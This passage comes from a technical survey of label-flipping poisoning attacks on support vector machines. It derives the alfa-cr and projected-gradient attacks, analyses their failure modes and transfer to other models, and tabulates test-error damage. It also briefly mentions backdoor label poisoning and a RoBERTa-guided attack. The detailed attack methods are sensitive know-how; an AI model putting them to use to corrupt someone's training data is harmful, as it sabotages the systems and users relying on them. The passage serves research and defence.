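Correlated clusters may train thousands of SVMs to measure the effect of each label change, whereas a gradient can estimate the effect of changing any label from a single trained SVM. But a gradient describes small changes, and a label can only jump from +1 to −1 or back. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues addressed this with alfa-cr, short for "ALFA with continuous label relaxation". The attacker treats labels as if they could take any value in an interval, follows the gradient, and from time to time converts the result back into real flips.

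### Soft labels and hard flips

Let z be the list of soft labels, and f_z the SVM trained on them. The attacker tries to maximise

V(z) = ½‖w_z‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f_z(xᵢ)).

This is the SVM's training objective, except that the losses use the clean labels y, while the SVM trains on the altered labels z. A high V therefore means that the tainted SVM fits the correct labels badly or has large weights.

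A point with soft label zᵢ has a training loss of max(0, 1 − zᵢ f(xᵢ)). At zᵢ = 0.5 the loss disappears only when the score reaches 2, and at zᵢ = 0 it is 1 whatever the score, so the point has no influence on the boundary. The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the clean SVM and set z to the clean labels.
2. Compute the gradient of V, move every label a small step along it, and clip any label that leaves the interval.
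3. Retrain on the soft labels. If V is at least as high as the best value so far, save these labels.
4. After every N/L steps (rounded down), raise the number of hard flips by one. Go back to the clean labels and flip those that differ most from the saved soft labels. Continue from step 2 with the flipped labels.
5. Stop when there are L hard flips.

The attacker allows N steps in total, so the attack trains about N + 1 SVMs. Each conversion in step 4 starts from the clean labels, so the attacker can drop an earlier flip if the ranking has changed.

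### How the SVM responds to one label

Suppose the attacker changes the label zₖ of one training point slightly. The point's own term in the score changes immediately. Retraining then changes the dual coefficients α and the constant b by amounts that the SVM's optimality conditions determine.

Every margin vector i satisfies zᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 exactly, and must still do so after retraining. Reserve vectors stay at α = 0 and error vectors at α = C as long as the change is small enough. Only b and the coefficients of the margin vectors can respond. Write Δαⱼ and Δb for their rates of change as zₖ grows. The score of any input x then changes at the rate

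Δf(x) = αₖ K(x, xₖ) + Σⱼ zⱼ K(x, xⱼ) Δαⱼ + Δb,

where the sum runs over the margin vectors. Differentiating the optimality conditions gives

Δf(xᵢ) = 0 for every margin vector i other than k,

Δf(xₖ) = −f(xₖ)/zₖ if k is itself a margin vector, and

αₖ + Σⱼ zⱼ Δαⱼ = 0.

The last line comes from the condition Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ = 0. With s margin vectors there are s + 1 linear equations and s + 1 unknowns. The coefficients of the unknowns are the same whichever label changes, so the attacker can invert one matrix and use the inverse for all n labels.

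The chain rule then carries the response through to V. After some cancelling, the slope of V with respect to zₖ is

αₖ f(xₖ) + Σⱼ Δαⱼ − C Σᵢ yᵢ Δf(xᵢ),

where the last sum covers the training points whose clean margin yᵢ f(xᵢ) is below 1. The first two terms are the change in ½‖w‖², and the last is the change in the losses.

In the four-point example, with C = 1, the clean SVM is f(x) = x, and the margin vectors at −1 and 1 both have α = ½. Per unit increase in the label at 1, the equations give Δα = −¼ for the point at −1, Δα = −¾ for the point at 1, and Δb = −½. Every point has zero clean loss, so the slope of V is ½ − 1 = −½, and the attacker should lower the label. For a label of 0.9, the gradient predicts f(x) = 1.05x + 0.05. Retraining gives 1.056x + 0.056, which is close to the prediction.

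But the boundary has moved in an unhelpful direction, to about −0.05, farther from the point whose label the attacker weakened. A label of 0.9 requires a score of 1.11 for zero loss, and the SVM can still reach that score by raising α.

### The 2012 attack that supplied the method

This calculation comes from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), in which the attacker adds a point to the training data. The attacker copies a training point, gives the copy the other class's label, and then changes only its features, step by step, in the direction that most increases the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The linear system is nearly the same, except that the inserted point's kernel values change instead of a label. Biggio and colleagues took the idea from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's 2001 method for updating an SVM when new training data arrive.

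They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), using a linear SVM with C = 1 and 100 training images. In the runs they show, one inserted image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In the first round of each run, the inserted image was still an unmodified copy with the wrong label, so the error at that point was the result of a single random label flip. The final error was much higher, so most of the damage came from changing the pixels.

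A label-flipper cannot change pixels, so these figures are weak evidence of how well alfa-cr should work. Gradients also suit the 2012 attack better, because a pixel can take intermediate values and the attacker can insert the image that the ascent ends on. In alfa-cr, the attacker cannot use the labels that the ascent ends on.

### The gradient is zero for reserve vectors

If point k is a reserve vector, αₖ is 0 and the point is not among the margin vectors. Every term that could change the solution then drops out of the equations, so Δα, Δb and the slope of V are all 0. A reserve vector with signed margin m has no effect on the SVM until its soft label falls below 1/m, and the gradient at the clean label gives no information about what happens past that threshold.

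This is a problem because the 2011 attack flips reserve vectors first, and flipping them often does the most damage. Their labels can start to move only after changes to other labels have turned them into margin or error vectors. On well-separated data, most training points may be reserve vectors. If the attacker has to flip more labels than the ascent has moved, the remaining candidates are tied, and their order in the dataset decides which ones are flipped.

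The four-point example shows the consequence for one flip. The labels at −2 and 2 have zero gradient, and by symmetry the labels at −1 and 1 shrink together:

| Size of the labels at −1 and 1 | Score after retraining | α of these two points | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.11x | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.25x | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.71 | 1.41x | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.20x | 1.00 | 0.72 |

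With small steps, the ascent stops at about 0.71. V has doubled, but only because the weights have grown, and the SVM still classifies every input correctly. The attacker then flips the label at −1 or the one at 1. Flipping the label at −2 or 2 would have given an error of 50%, but the ascent never changed those labels.

The four-point example is unfavourable to the attack because it has no error vectors. When the classes overlap, some points are error vectors, with α = C, and their labels have an effect from the first step. On artificial data that a straight line could separate, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues raised a linear SVM's test error from 2.25% to 8% by flipping 20 of 200 labels with alfa-cr, so the attack can work.

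The example shows that the attacker needs the whole gradient, because the gradient of the losses alone is 0 for every label here and the ascent would never start. A comment in the 2015 pseudocode refers to the gradient of the losses alone, although the text derives the complete one.

### Other ways the ascent goes wrong

The equations assume that no training point changes kind. In the table, the points at −1 and 1 reach α = C when their labels shrink to 0.71, and from there the slope reverses. By the gradient at 0.8, shrinking the labels to 0.6 should raise V to 1.17, but V falls to 0.72. Biggio and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2012 because they could not easily compute the largest safe step. Searching for a good step length would have meant updating the SVM many times, so they used a small fixed step. In alfa-cr, the attacker retrains after each step and recomputes which points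 are margin vectors. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest starting each training from the previous solution to save time, and leave a faster update designed for label changes to future work.

Sometimes there are no margin vectors. For example, after a full flip of the label at 1, the points at 1 and 2 have α = 1 and the other two have α = 0. Any b from −2 to −1 then gives the same training objective, so Δb has no definite value, and a program needs a rule for this case.

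The hinge loss also has a corner at m = 1, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. The slope at the corner itself is usually taken as 0. On clean labels every margin vector has m = 1 exactly, so tiny numerical errors can change the gradient. In the four-point example, if the solver returns scores of −0.9999 and 0.9999 for the two margin vectors instead of −1 and 1, the program counts their losses and the gradient changes sign. The ascent step then moves both labels further from zero. If labels are limited to the interval from −1 to 1, clipping returns them to their clean values, and the ascent never leaves its starting point. A small tolerance around m = 1 avoids this.

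The choice of interval matters too, and the 2015 paper does not specify it. A point with a label of −3 can pull on the boundary three times as hard as a flipped point can, so a wide interval lets the ascent find damage that no set of flips can reproduce. A wide interval also breaks the ranking in step 4, which uses the size of each label's change and ignores its direction. If the ascent moves a positive label from 1 to 3, the change is 2, and the attacker may flip that label to −1, which moves it in the opposite direction. An interval of −1 to 1 prevents this.

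Even then, the conversion to hard flips can lose what the ascent gained. The gradient describes only small changes, such as moving a label from 1 to 0.7, and not a full flip to −1. If the attacker in the four-point example converted both labels that had moved, he would flip −1 and 1, the pair whose effects cancel. Converting one label at a time and retraining in between reduces this risk. But alfa-cr doesn't check whether a new hard flip has raised V. If V drops and the next few steps don't bring it back up, the saved soft labels stay as they were, and the next flip follows the old ranking.

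These problems depend on the type of SVM. In the small-C SVMs that Mohgaonkar and colleagues studied, a prediction's score is linear in the labels, so its gradient gives the exact effect of a full flip as well as of a small change. Replacing the hinge loss with a squared loss has a similar effect for any C, because the trained model's scores are again linear in the labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues mention that Lingam and colleagues' attack on graph networks trains a substitute model with a regression loss. For an ordinary SVM, Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact method uses the same optimality conditions as alfa-cr, but it can follow points as they change from one kind to another, which a gradient cannot do.

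### How this differs from ALFA's relaxation

ALFA also replaces a yes-or-no choice with a number in an interval, but its indicator q divides the weight between a point's two copies. In alfa-cr there is one copy, and its label shrinks. An indicator of 0.3 corresponds to a soft label of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 for a positive point, and the two training losses are:

| Signed margin m | ALFA with q = 0.3 | alfa-cr with z = 0.4 |
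|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

ALFA and alfa-cr assign the same loss to points inside the gap but different losses to points outside it. In ALFA, a point deep on its own side with 30% of its weight on the wrong label has a large loss and strongly affects the boundary. In alfa-cr, the same point has a soft label of 0.4, which gives it no loss and no effect on the boundary. ALFA therefore starts with the points that have the largest clean margins, while alfa-cr initially gets no signal from them.

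When every flip has the same cost, ALFA doesn't need to round its indicators. V includes the losses on the clean labels, which ALFA's expression leaves out.

### Gradients that do not pass through SVM training

Other attacks use gradients to choose which labels to flip without calculating how retraining changes the SVM. Zhao, An and colleagues' projected gradient ascent does account for retraining. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021) used it as a baseline for a method that relies less on gradients, in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*.

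Vasu and colleagues train boosted decision trees and compute the gradient of each training point's loss with respect to the trees' prediction for that point. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class and y is 1 or 0. The gradient is close to 0 for easy points, which the trees classify correctly with high confidence. The attacker builds a pool mostly from these points and adds a small random sample of the others to preserve the overall distribution of the data. The pool contains at most 50% to 70% of the training set.

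The attack does not use the gradient after this step. In the simplest version, the attacker flips random labels from the pool, retrains, and after many trials keeps the set with the highest error on validation data. A second version runs ALFA's alternation inside the pool with a linear programme, and a third replaces the linear programme with a sort. As with ALFA, the linear programme and the sort choose the same flips when every flip counts equally toward the attacker's budget. In one test on malware data, 1,161 of the 1,200 flipped points had small gradients. The method is therefore closer to furthest-first and ALFA than to alfa-cr, but it uses a tree model to determine which points count as far from the boundary.

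Most of the experiments attacked logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The sorting version did more damage than projected gradient ascent in 16 of 18 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The SVM results are thinner. The table shows the error of an SVM after the attacker flipped 30% of the labels, using an SVM to plan the attack:

| Dataset | Error of the attacked SVM | Error of logistic regression on clean labels |
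|---|---|---|
| Wine | 30.0% | 1.5% |
| Australian (credit) | 42.2% | 12.2% |
| Spambase | 41.2% | 6.8% |
| Banknote | 35.1% | 1.9% |
| Skin | 29.4% | 8.3% |

Vasu and colleagues give no clean error for the SVM, so the last column is only a rough guide to the starting point. They also don't compare the SVM results with random flips or with ALFA. An error of about 30% after flipping 30% of the labels is not impressive for chosen flips, because a flexible classifier would reach it by learning the wrong class if the flipped labels filled whole regions of the data. The attack also uses validation data to select its best round, and the paper reports victims' errors on validation data, which probably makes the figures a little too high.

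*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) uses the training gradient to choose flips. The victim trains a model in many small steps, each on a batch of examples, and the attacker can change some labels in each batch before the victim trains on it. The attacker chooses flips that either turn the step as far as possible from the direction the unflipped labels would give, or steer it towards a particular model the attacker wants the victim to end up with.

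The attacker doesn't need soft labels here because he compares whole flips. In a linear SVM trained this way, a reserve vector adds nothing to the step with its clean label and adds its full feature vector after a flip, so the attacker would find it immediately by this comparison. But the paper attacks models trained with cross-entropy, and its attacker plans only one step ahead. He also needs access to every batch throughout training, whereas the alfa-cr attacker changes a stored dataset once.

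## What can an attacker do without knowing the victim's model?

An attacker using alfa-cr needs the victim's kernel, value of C and training data. Outside an experiment, an attacker probably doesn't know which kind of classifier the victim will train. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues suggested that such an attacker train a substitute model, plan the flips against it, and let the victim train on the same tainted labels.

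### One objective for several learners

Their attack works on any learner that minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times a sum of losses. They used three linear ones, whose losses depend only on the signed margin m:

| Learner | Loss of a training point |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | max(0, 1 − m) |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + exp(−m)) |
| Least-squares SVM | (1 − m)² |

They call the third a squared hinge loss, but as written it is a plain squared error, which penalises a point at m = 3 as much as one at m = −1. They also treat the constant b as the weight of a feature that always equals 1, which removes the condition Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ = 0.

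The attacker starts from an objective model, which is any rule that gives each input the label he would like. He then fits a linear classifier with weights w\* to that rule. For an integrity attack, he trains it on the inputs he cares about, so a spammer would label his own messages "legitimate". For an availability attack, he trains it on the victim's training set with every label flipped. In both cases he looks for the L flips that maximise

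U = (w · w\*) / (‖w‖ ‖w\*‖),

the cosine of the angle between w\* and the weights w that the learner gets from the tainted labels.

For availability attacks, this is the same criterion as in alfa-tilt, except that b now counts as one of the weights. The loss depends only on the product of label and score, so flipping every label reverses the sign of the trained classifier, and w\* is the clean weight vector times −1. Turning w towards w\* therefore turns it away from the clean weights. As a stand-in for error, the angle has the same weakness here as in alfa-tilt.

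### Projected gradient ascent

Zhao and colleagues call their algorithm projected gradient ascent, or PGA. Each label has an indicator qᵢ, as in ALFA, and the tainted label is zᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2qᵢ). The attacker relaxes the indicators to the interval from 0 to 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every indicator a random value, convert the indicators into whole flips, and train a classifier on the flipped labels.
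2. Move the indicators a small step along the gradient of U.
3. Project them back onto the budget, by clipping each one to the interval and then reducing their sum to at most L.
4. Go back to the clean labels and flip those with the largest indicators.
5. Retrain on the flipped labels, and repeat from step 2 until the search converges or reaches a limit.

To reduce the sum in step 3, the attacker subtracts the same amount from every indicator and replaces negative results with 0. With a budget of one flip, indicators of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

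If the sum in the printed rule for step 4 is a running total, the rule has the same error as the 2012 ALFA pseudocode, and an implementation should flip the L largest instead.

The gradient is simpler than in alfa-cr. The trained weights are w = Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ xᵢ, and Zhao and colleagues treat the dual coefficients α as fixed, so changing zᵢ by one unit changes w by αᵢ xᵢ. Retraining would also change α, which alfa-cr accounts for by solving the SVM's optimality conditions, so this gradient is only approximate. Multiplying out their chain rule gives the slope of U with respect to qᵢ as

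−2 αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · g), where g = (w\*/‖w\*‖ − U w/‖w‖) / ‖w‖.

The cosine rises fastest when w moves in the direction of the vector g. The attacker flips a label if its point pulls w away from that direction, and points with a large α count for more.

At the clean labels of an availability attack, w\* points exactly opposite to w, so U is −1 and g is 0. The slope is then zero for every label, so an ascent that began there would never move, and the random start matters for this reason. Reserve vectors also have zero slope, as in alfa-cr, because their α is 0. Logistic regression doesn't have this second problem, since every training point has a positive α. In the small-C SVMs of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, α is actually fixed, so the formula is exact.

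The result can depend heavily on where the search starts. In the five-point example, the search stays with whichever kind of flip it begins with. Zhao and colleagues ran PGA 50 times and kept the best result. If an attacker did this in that example, comparing runs by angle would select the flip that causes two errors, while counting errors would select the flip that causes three.

For kernel SVMs, the attacker replaces xᵢ with its feature vector. An RBF kernel's feature vectors are infinitely long, so Zhao and colleagues approximate them with random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random weighted sums of the input's coordinates. The inner product of two points' random Fourier features is close to their kernel value.

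### Does it beat the earlier attacks?

Zhao and colleagues compared PGA with ALFA and with the best of 50 random draws, using a linear SVM as the victim. They report that PGA did significantly more damage than both. On W8a, a dataset of 10,000 points, PGA reduced accuracy from 90% to 30% when the attacker flipped 30% of the labels.

This supports the abstract's claim that PGA outperforms "existing baselines" only if the baselines are ALFA and random flips. The experiments left out alfa-tilt, alfa-cr and correlated clusters, which had appeared two years earlier. PGA also had 50 attempts, while ALFA follows a single path. An attack that tries to reverse the classifier also has an advantage once accuracy falls below 50%, where ALFA tends to stop.

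The accuracy in this comparison is also on the training points, so it doesn't show how often the SVM would misclassify new inputs. Vasu and colleagues later ran PGA against logistic regression and measured errors on separate validation data. The table compares the errors they measured with those Zhao and colleagues found for logistic regression, both with 30% of labels flipped.

| Dataset | Error found by Zhao and colleagues | Error found by Vasu and colleagues |
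|---|---|---|
| Australian (credit) | 47% | 30.6% |
| Spambase | 52% | 37.7% |
| Skin | 41% | 39.2% |

The two teams may have used different settings, so the choice of evaluation data may not explain the whole gap. But the original figures probably overestimate test error.

Zhao and colleagues also found that PGA scales better than ALFA, because each round of PGA trains one linear classifier, while ALFA solves two growing optimisation problems. But when every flip counts equally against the attacker's budget, ALFA's second problem can be solved by sorting, so a better implementation of ALFA would remove most of that advantage. Vasu and colleagues timed PGA at 193 seconds per round, against 21 seconds for their own sorting attack.

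### Planning on one model and attacking another

The idea of transfer came from a small test with 100 artificial points in two dimensions. Zhao and colleagues computed integrity attacks against five models: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, and SVMs with a quadratic and an RBF kernel. With 20 flips, each attack brought its model close to the attacker's objective, and all five attacks flipped very similar sets of points.

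They then tested transfer with availability attacks on three real datasets, flipping 30% of the labels. Each of the five models served as a substitute, and the victims were the same five models plus a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Here are the results for the SVMs with the ordinary hinge loss:

| Dataset | Substitute SVM | Accuracy of linear victim | Accuracy of polynomial victim | Accuracy of RBF victim |
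|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Linear | 40% | 63% | 49% |
| Australian | Polynomial | 67% | 53% | 52% |
| Australian | RBF | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| Spambase | Linear | 45% | 62% | 55% |
| Spambase | Polynomial | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| Spambase | RBF | 83% | 84% | 54% |
| Skin | Linear | 56% | 59% | 58% |
| Skin | Polynomial | 90% | 52% | 77% |
| Skin | RBF | 94% | 91% | 38% |

Attacks planned on an RBF SVM barely affected linear victims. On the Skin dataset, such an attack cut an RBF victim's accuracy to 38%, but a linear SVM trained on the same labels still got 94% right. Attacks planned on a linear SVM worked well even against the RBF victim, and on the Australian dataset they did more damage than attacks planned on an RBF SVM.

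The other linear models show the same pattern. In all 27 combinations of linear substitute and linear victim, accuracy fell to 59% or less. With an RBF substitute and a linear victim, accuracy never fell below 69%. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the method works against black-box linear models, which is the best-supported part of the result.

Two of the other victims provide almost no evidence about transfer. The nearest-neighbour classifier was 69% to 75% accurate whichever substitute the attacker used. MATLAB's default version, which Zhao and colleagues used, copies the label of the single nearest training point. A training point's nearest neighbour is itself, so the classifier repeats the 30% of labels that are wrong and gets the other 70% right, whichever labels the attacker flipped. The decision trees were 62% to 76% accurate and probably memorised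 most of their labels too.

Naive Bayes is a better test because it cannot memorise single points. On Spambase, its accuracy was 35% when the attacker used a linear SVM to choose which labels to flip, and 78% when the attacker used an RBF SVM. So linear substitutes can also work against a quite different kind of learner.

### Why linear substitutes might do better

Zhao and colleagues don't explain why linear substitutes work better. PGA may be worse at attacking nonlinear models, so flips planned on a nonlinear substitute would do little damage even to that substitute and have little effect to transfer to the victim. On Spambase, the polynomial SVM kept 76% accuracy when the flips were planned on a polynomial SVM, but fell to 62% when they were planned on a linear SVM.

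The geometry of the flips may also matter. To turn a linear boundary, the attacker needs flips that all pull in the same direction, and these tend to cluster in large regions. A flexible classifier trained on those labels will learn the wrong class there. But flips chosen to bend an RBF boundary locally can cancel out in a linear model, which fits all regions with the same weights.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied a related question for attackers who insert new training points and adjust their features. If the attacker moves a point a small distance ε along the substitute's gradient, the victim's loss rises by about

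ε × (length of the victim's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack therefore transfers well when the gradients point the same way and the victim's gradient is large. A label can't move by a small distance, so the formula doesn't apply directly to flips, but the corresponding condition would be that both models rank the labels in a similar order.

Their experiments led to different advice about substitutes. They used 500 images of handwritten 8s and 9s and inserted points until the inserted points made up 20% of the training set. The best substitutes were usually those regularised about as strongly as the victim, though attacks planned on weakly fitted logistic and ridge models (ridge is a linear classifier with squared loss) also transferred well to linear victims. Some attacks planned on a substitute did more damage than attacks planned on the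 victim itself, which they attribute to smoother substitutes helping the search find better solutions.

This is consistent with the 2017 result, because Zhao and colleagues compared types of model, while Demontis and colleagues also compared strong and weak regularisation within each type.

### Not knowing C or the training data

An attacker who guesses the learner correctly can still guess C wrongly and completely misjudge the effect of a flip. In the earlier set of 101 points, with 50 at 1, 50 at −1 and an outlier at 90, flipping the outlier's label has no effect on a linear SVM with C = 1. With C = 0.02, which is within the range that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found by tuning, retraining after the same flip gives f(x) = 0.18x − 0.82, which puts all 50 points at 1 on the wrong side. This happens because the α of each correctly labelled point can rise only to 0.02, so together these points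 can no longer offset the outlier. An attacker who assumed C = 1 would therefore reject the only flip that works.

In this example, the more strongly regularised SVM is more fragile. Demontis and colleagues found the opposite on average for attacks that insert points, and they recommend that attackers find out how strongly the victim regularises its model before choosing a substitute.

An attacker needs the training data more in a label-flip attack than in other attacks. To choose which labels to flip, he has to see at least the points whose labels he can change, and PGA uses the whole training set with its clean labels. A spam filter user sees only his own inbox. He could train a substitute model on that and similar public emails, but its decision boundary may differ from the victim's.

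### Other transfer tests

Vasu and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment with their own attack, again flipping 30% of the labels. These are the errors on validation data for the combinations with SVMs:

| Dataset | Planned on logistic regression, victim SVM | Planned on SVM, victim SVM | Planned on SVM, victim logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 30.0% | 30.0% | 13.8% |
| Australian | 48.3% | 42.2% | 23.2% |
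| Spambase | 35.1% | 41.2% | 28.8% |
| Banknote | 31.9% | 35.1% | 40.2% |
| Skin | 31.0% | 29.4% | 7.6% |

Flips chosen using logistic regression hurt the SVM about as much as flips chosen using the SVM itself. On Skin, flips chosen using the SVM had no effect on logistic regression, whose error with clean labels is 8.3%. This seems to conflict with the good transfer between linear models reported in 2017, unless Vasu and colleagues kept the RBF kernel that scikit-learn's standard SVM uses by default, which would make their SVM nonlinear.

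They also attacked a malware classifier built from boosted decision trees by flipping 10% of the labels. Its error rose from 2.2% to 29% when they used logistic regression to choose the flips, but only to 5.3% when they used the tree model itself. The logistic regression misclassified 41% of the malware data even when trained on clean labels, so a substitute model doesn't have to be accurate to be useful to an attacker.

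More recent tests involving SVMs are scarce. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach list SVM-based transfer attacks as future work, although two of their experiments amount to transfer tests. In the first, they trained a linear classifier on the artificial Moon data, flipped the labels of points far from its boundary, and trained an RBF SVM on the altered data. The SVM's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.0% with 10% of labels flipped and to 71.7% with 25%. The attack worked even though no straight line separates Moon's two classes.

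In the second, they used the language model RoBERTa to pick influential film reviews and flipped their labels. With 40% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 77.2%, while an RBF SVM's fell only from 91.1% to 85.8%. The SVM used features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. If the fine-tuning was on clean labels, those features would already separate the classes well and make the SVM seem more robust than it is.

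Neither experiment shows how much of the damage random flips would have done. That matters because an SVM's tolerance for wrong labels varies a lot between datasets. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a linear SVM lost 6.6 percentage points on small pictures of clothing when 10% of labels were wrong. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), an SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of labels were wrong, which suggests the data had many classes.

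The broadest test of an attacker without full knowledge was on image classifiers rather than SVMs. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes label flips that plant a backdoor, so that the trained network misclassifies pictures containing a trigger. The attack still worked when the attacker had limited knowledge of the network's architecture, training settings and data. The table shows what the attackers in each set of experiments did not know.

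| Experiments | Learner or kernel | C or other settings | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: flips | Unknown | Not tested | Known |
| Vasu and colleagues: flips | Unknown | Not tested | Known |
| Bal and colleagues: flips | Unknown | Several values of C and γ | Known |
| Demontis and colleagues: inserted points and evasion | Unknown | Strong and weak regularisation | Unknown in the evasion tests |
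| *Label Poisoning is All You Need*: backdoor flips, no SVMs | Partly unknown | Partly unknown | Partly unknown |

Zhao and colleagues measured transfer only for availability attacks. For integrity attacks, their evidence of transfer is that the flips look similar on 100 artificial points.

### Predicting which labels an attacker will flip

If attacks on different models pick similar points, a defender could use this to decide which labels to check. According to its abstract, the 2017 paper provides a defence algorithm that identifies the points most likely to be attacked, but the paper only discusses the idea, and its experiments don't test any defence.

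In Zhao and colleagues' artificial data, the flipped points formed two clusters, one in each class, so a defender who finds one wrong label should check its neighbours. Most of the flipped points were also far from the centre of the data, so the defender could check the points farthest from the centre first.

A defender could run PGA on his own data with several models and check the labels that the attack flips for most of them. But his labels may already be tainted, so his models could be wrong about which points are extreme. He would also have to guess the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues name this as a main difficulty, since the best flips for ruining a spam filter differ from the best flips for getting one sender's messages through.

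## How much test error does each attack cause per flipped label?

Most published measurements of label flips on SVMs assume an attacker with full knowledge, who plans the attack using the victim's own training set and settings. We can use these measurements to calculate the damage per flip, which is the rise in test error, in percentage points, divided by the number of labels flipped. If 20 flips raise the error from 5% to 15%, the damage per flip is 0.5 percentage points.

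The test error caused by each flip depends on the size of the training set. One flip changes 1% of the labels in a set of 100 but only 0.2% in a set of 500, so comparing experiments of different sizes also requires the rise in error for each 1% of labels flipped. A rise of one percentage point per 1% flipped is a useful reference. It is roughly what flips cause in a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point, because each wrong label affects only the inputs closest to it. A higher rate means that the flips also cause errors around correctly labelled points.

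Four sets of experiments compare chosen flips with the simple rules. Xiao and colleagues ran the 2012 experiments, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues ran those published in 2015.

| Experiment | Training points | Labels flipped | Test points | C | RBF kernel's γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, artificial data | 100 | 20 (20%) | 800 | 1 | not given |
| 2012, ten real datasets | 100, 200 or 300 | until the error reaches 50% | 800 | 1 | not given |
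| 2015, artificial data | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2015, five real datasets | 500 | up to 20% | 500 | tuned, 0.0078 to 64 | tuned, 0.0078 to 0.25 |

The real datasets come from the website of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM program. The 2012 results on them are averages over 60 repetitions, while the results on artificial data come from one training set for each case.

### Twenty flips on artificial data

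The artificial points have two features, and the border between the classes is either straight or a parabola. These are the test errors from 2012, after 20 flips among 100 labels:

| Border and kernel | Clean | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
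| Curved, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

ALFA did the most damage in every case, at 1.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8 per flip from the top row down. Furthest-first caused 0.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and random and nearest-first flips never caused more than 0.3. With an RBF kernel, furthest-first came within 6 points of ALFA on the straight border but fell 28 points short on the curved one, so no single figure describes its strength, even within this one experiment.

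The 2015 experiment had 200 training points, so 20 flips changed 10% of the labels. The random column shows the best of ten draws.

| Border and kernel | Clean | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA | alfa-cr | alfa-tilt | Correlated clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 2.25% | 5.5% | 4.125% | 4.875% | 4.875% | 8% | 5.125% | 10% |
| Straight, RBF | 2.25% | 5.5% | 6.25% | 2.375% | 10.375% | 14.5% | 16.375% | 11.875% |
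| Curved, linear | 25.5% | 25.75% | 25% | 26.75% | 27.5% | 26.875% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Curved, RBF | 2.5% | 5.875% | 6% | 2.875% | 14.625% | 13.125% | 8.625% | 21.75% |

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues say that their four attacks generally caused higher error rates than the simple rules. This is clear under the RBF kernel but much less clear under the linear one. On the straight border, the linear SVM misclassified 39 of the 800 test points after ALFA's flips, 41 after alfa-tilt's and 44 after random ones. Differences this small could easily reverse with another training set. On the curved border, alfa-tilt's flips slightly improved the linear SVM.

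No attack caused the most test error in every case. Correlated clusters did best on the straight border with a linear kernel and on the curved border with an RBF kernel, and tied with ALFA in a third case. Alfa-tilt did best on the straight border with an RBF kernel. Nobody has computed the optimal flips for problems of this size, but they would cause at least as much error as the best attack in the table, so an attack's gap to the best one is the minimum by which it fell short of optimal. With an RBF kernel, alfa-tilt fell short by at least 13 points of error on the curved border, and correlated clusters by at least 4.5 on the straight one.

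Averaging over the four cases gives a rough comparison of the damage each attack does with the amount of computing it needs. The training counts for alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters are estimates that assume 100 rounds.

| Attack | Average damage per flip | SVMs the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest-first | 0.05 | 1 |
| Nearest-first | 0.11 | 1 |
| Random, best of ten | 0.13 | 10 |
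| alfa-tilt | 0.28 | about 100 |
| ALFA | 0.31 | about 10 |
| alfa-cr | 0.38 | about 100 |
| Correlated clusters | 0.48 | more than 2,000 |

Correlated clusters does about one and a half times as much damage as ALFA but requires at least 200 times as many trainings, so ALFA is the best choice for an attacker with little computing power.

### Doubling the share of flips more than doubled the damage

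Both experiments tested ALFA and used the same kinds of border, the same two kernels and C = 1. The next table gives the rise in error for each 1% of labels flipped.

| Border and kernel | ALFA in 2012, 20% flipped | ALFA in 2015, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Straight, RBF | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Curved, linear | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Curved, RBF | 1.8 | 1.2 |

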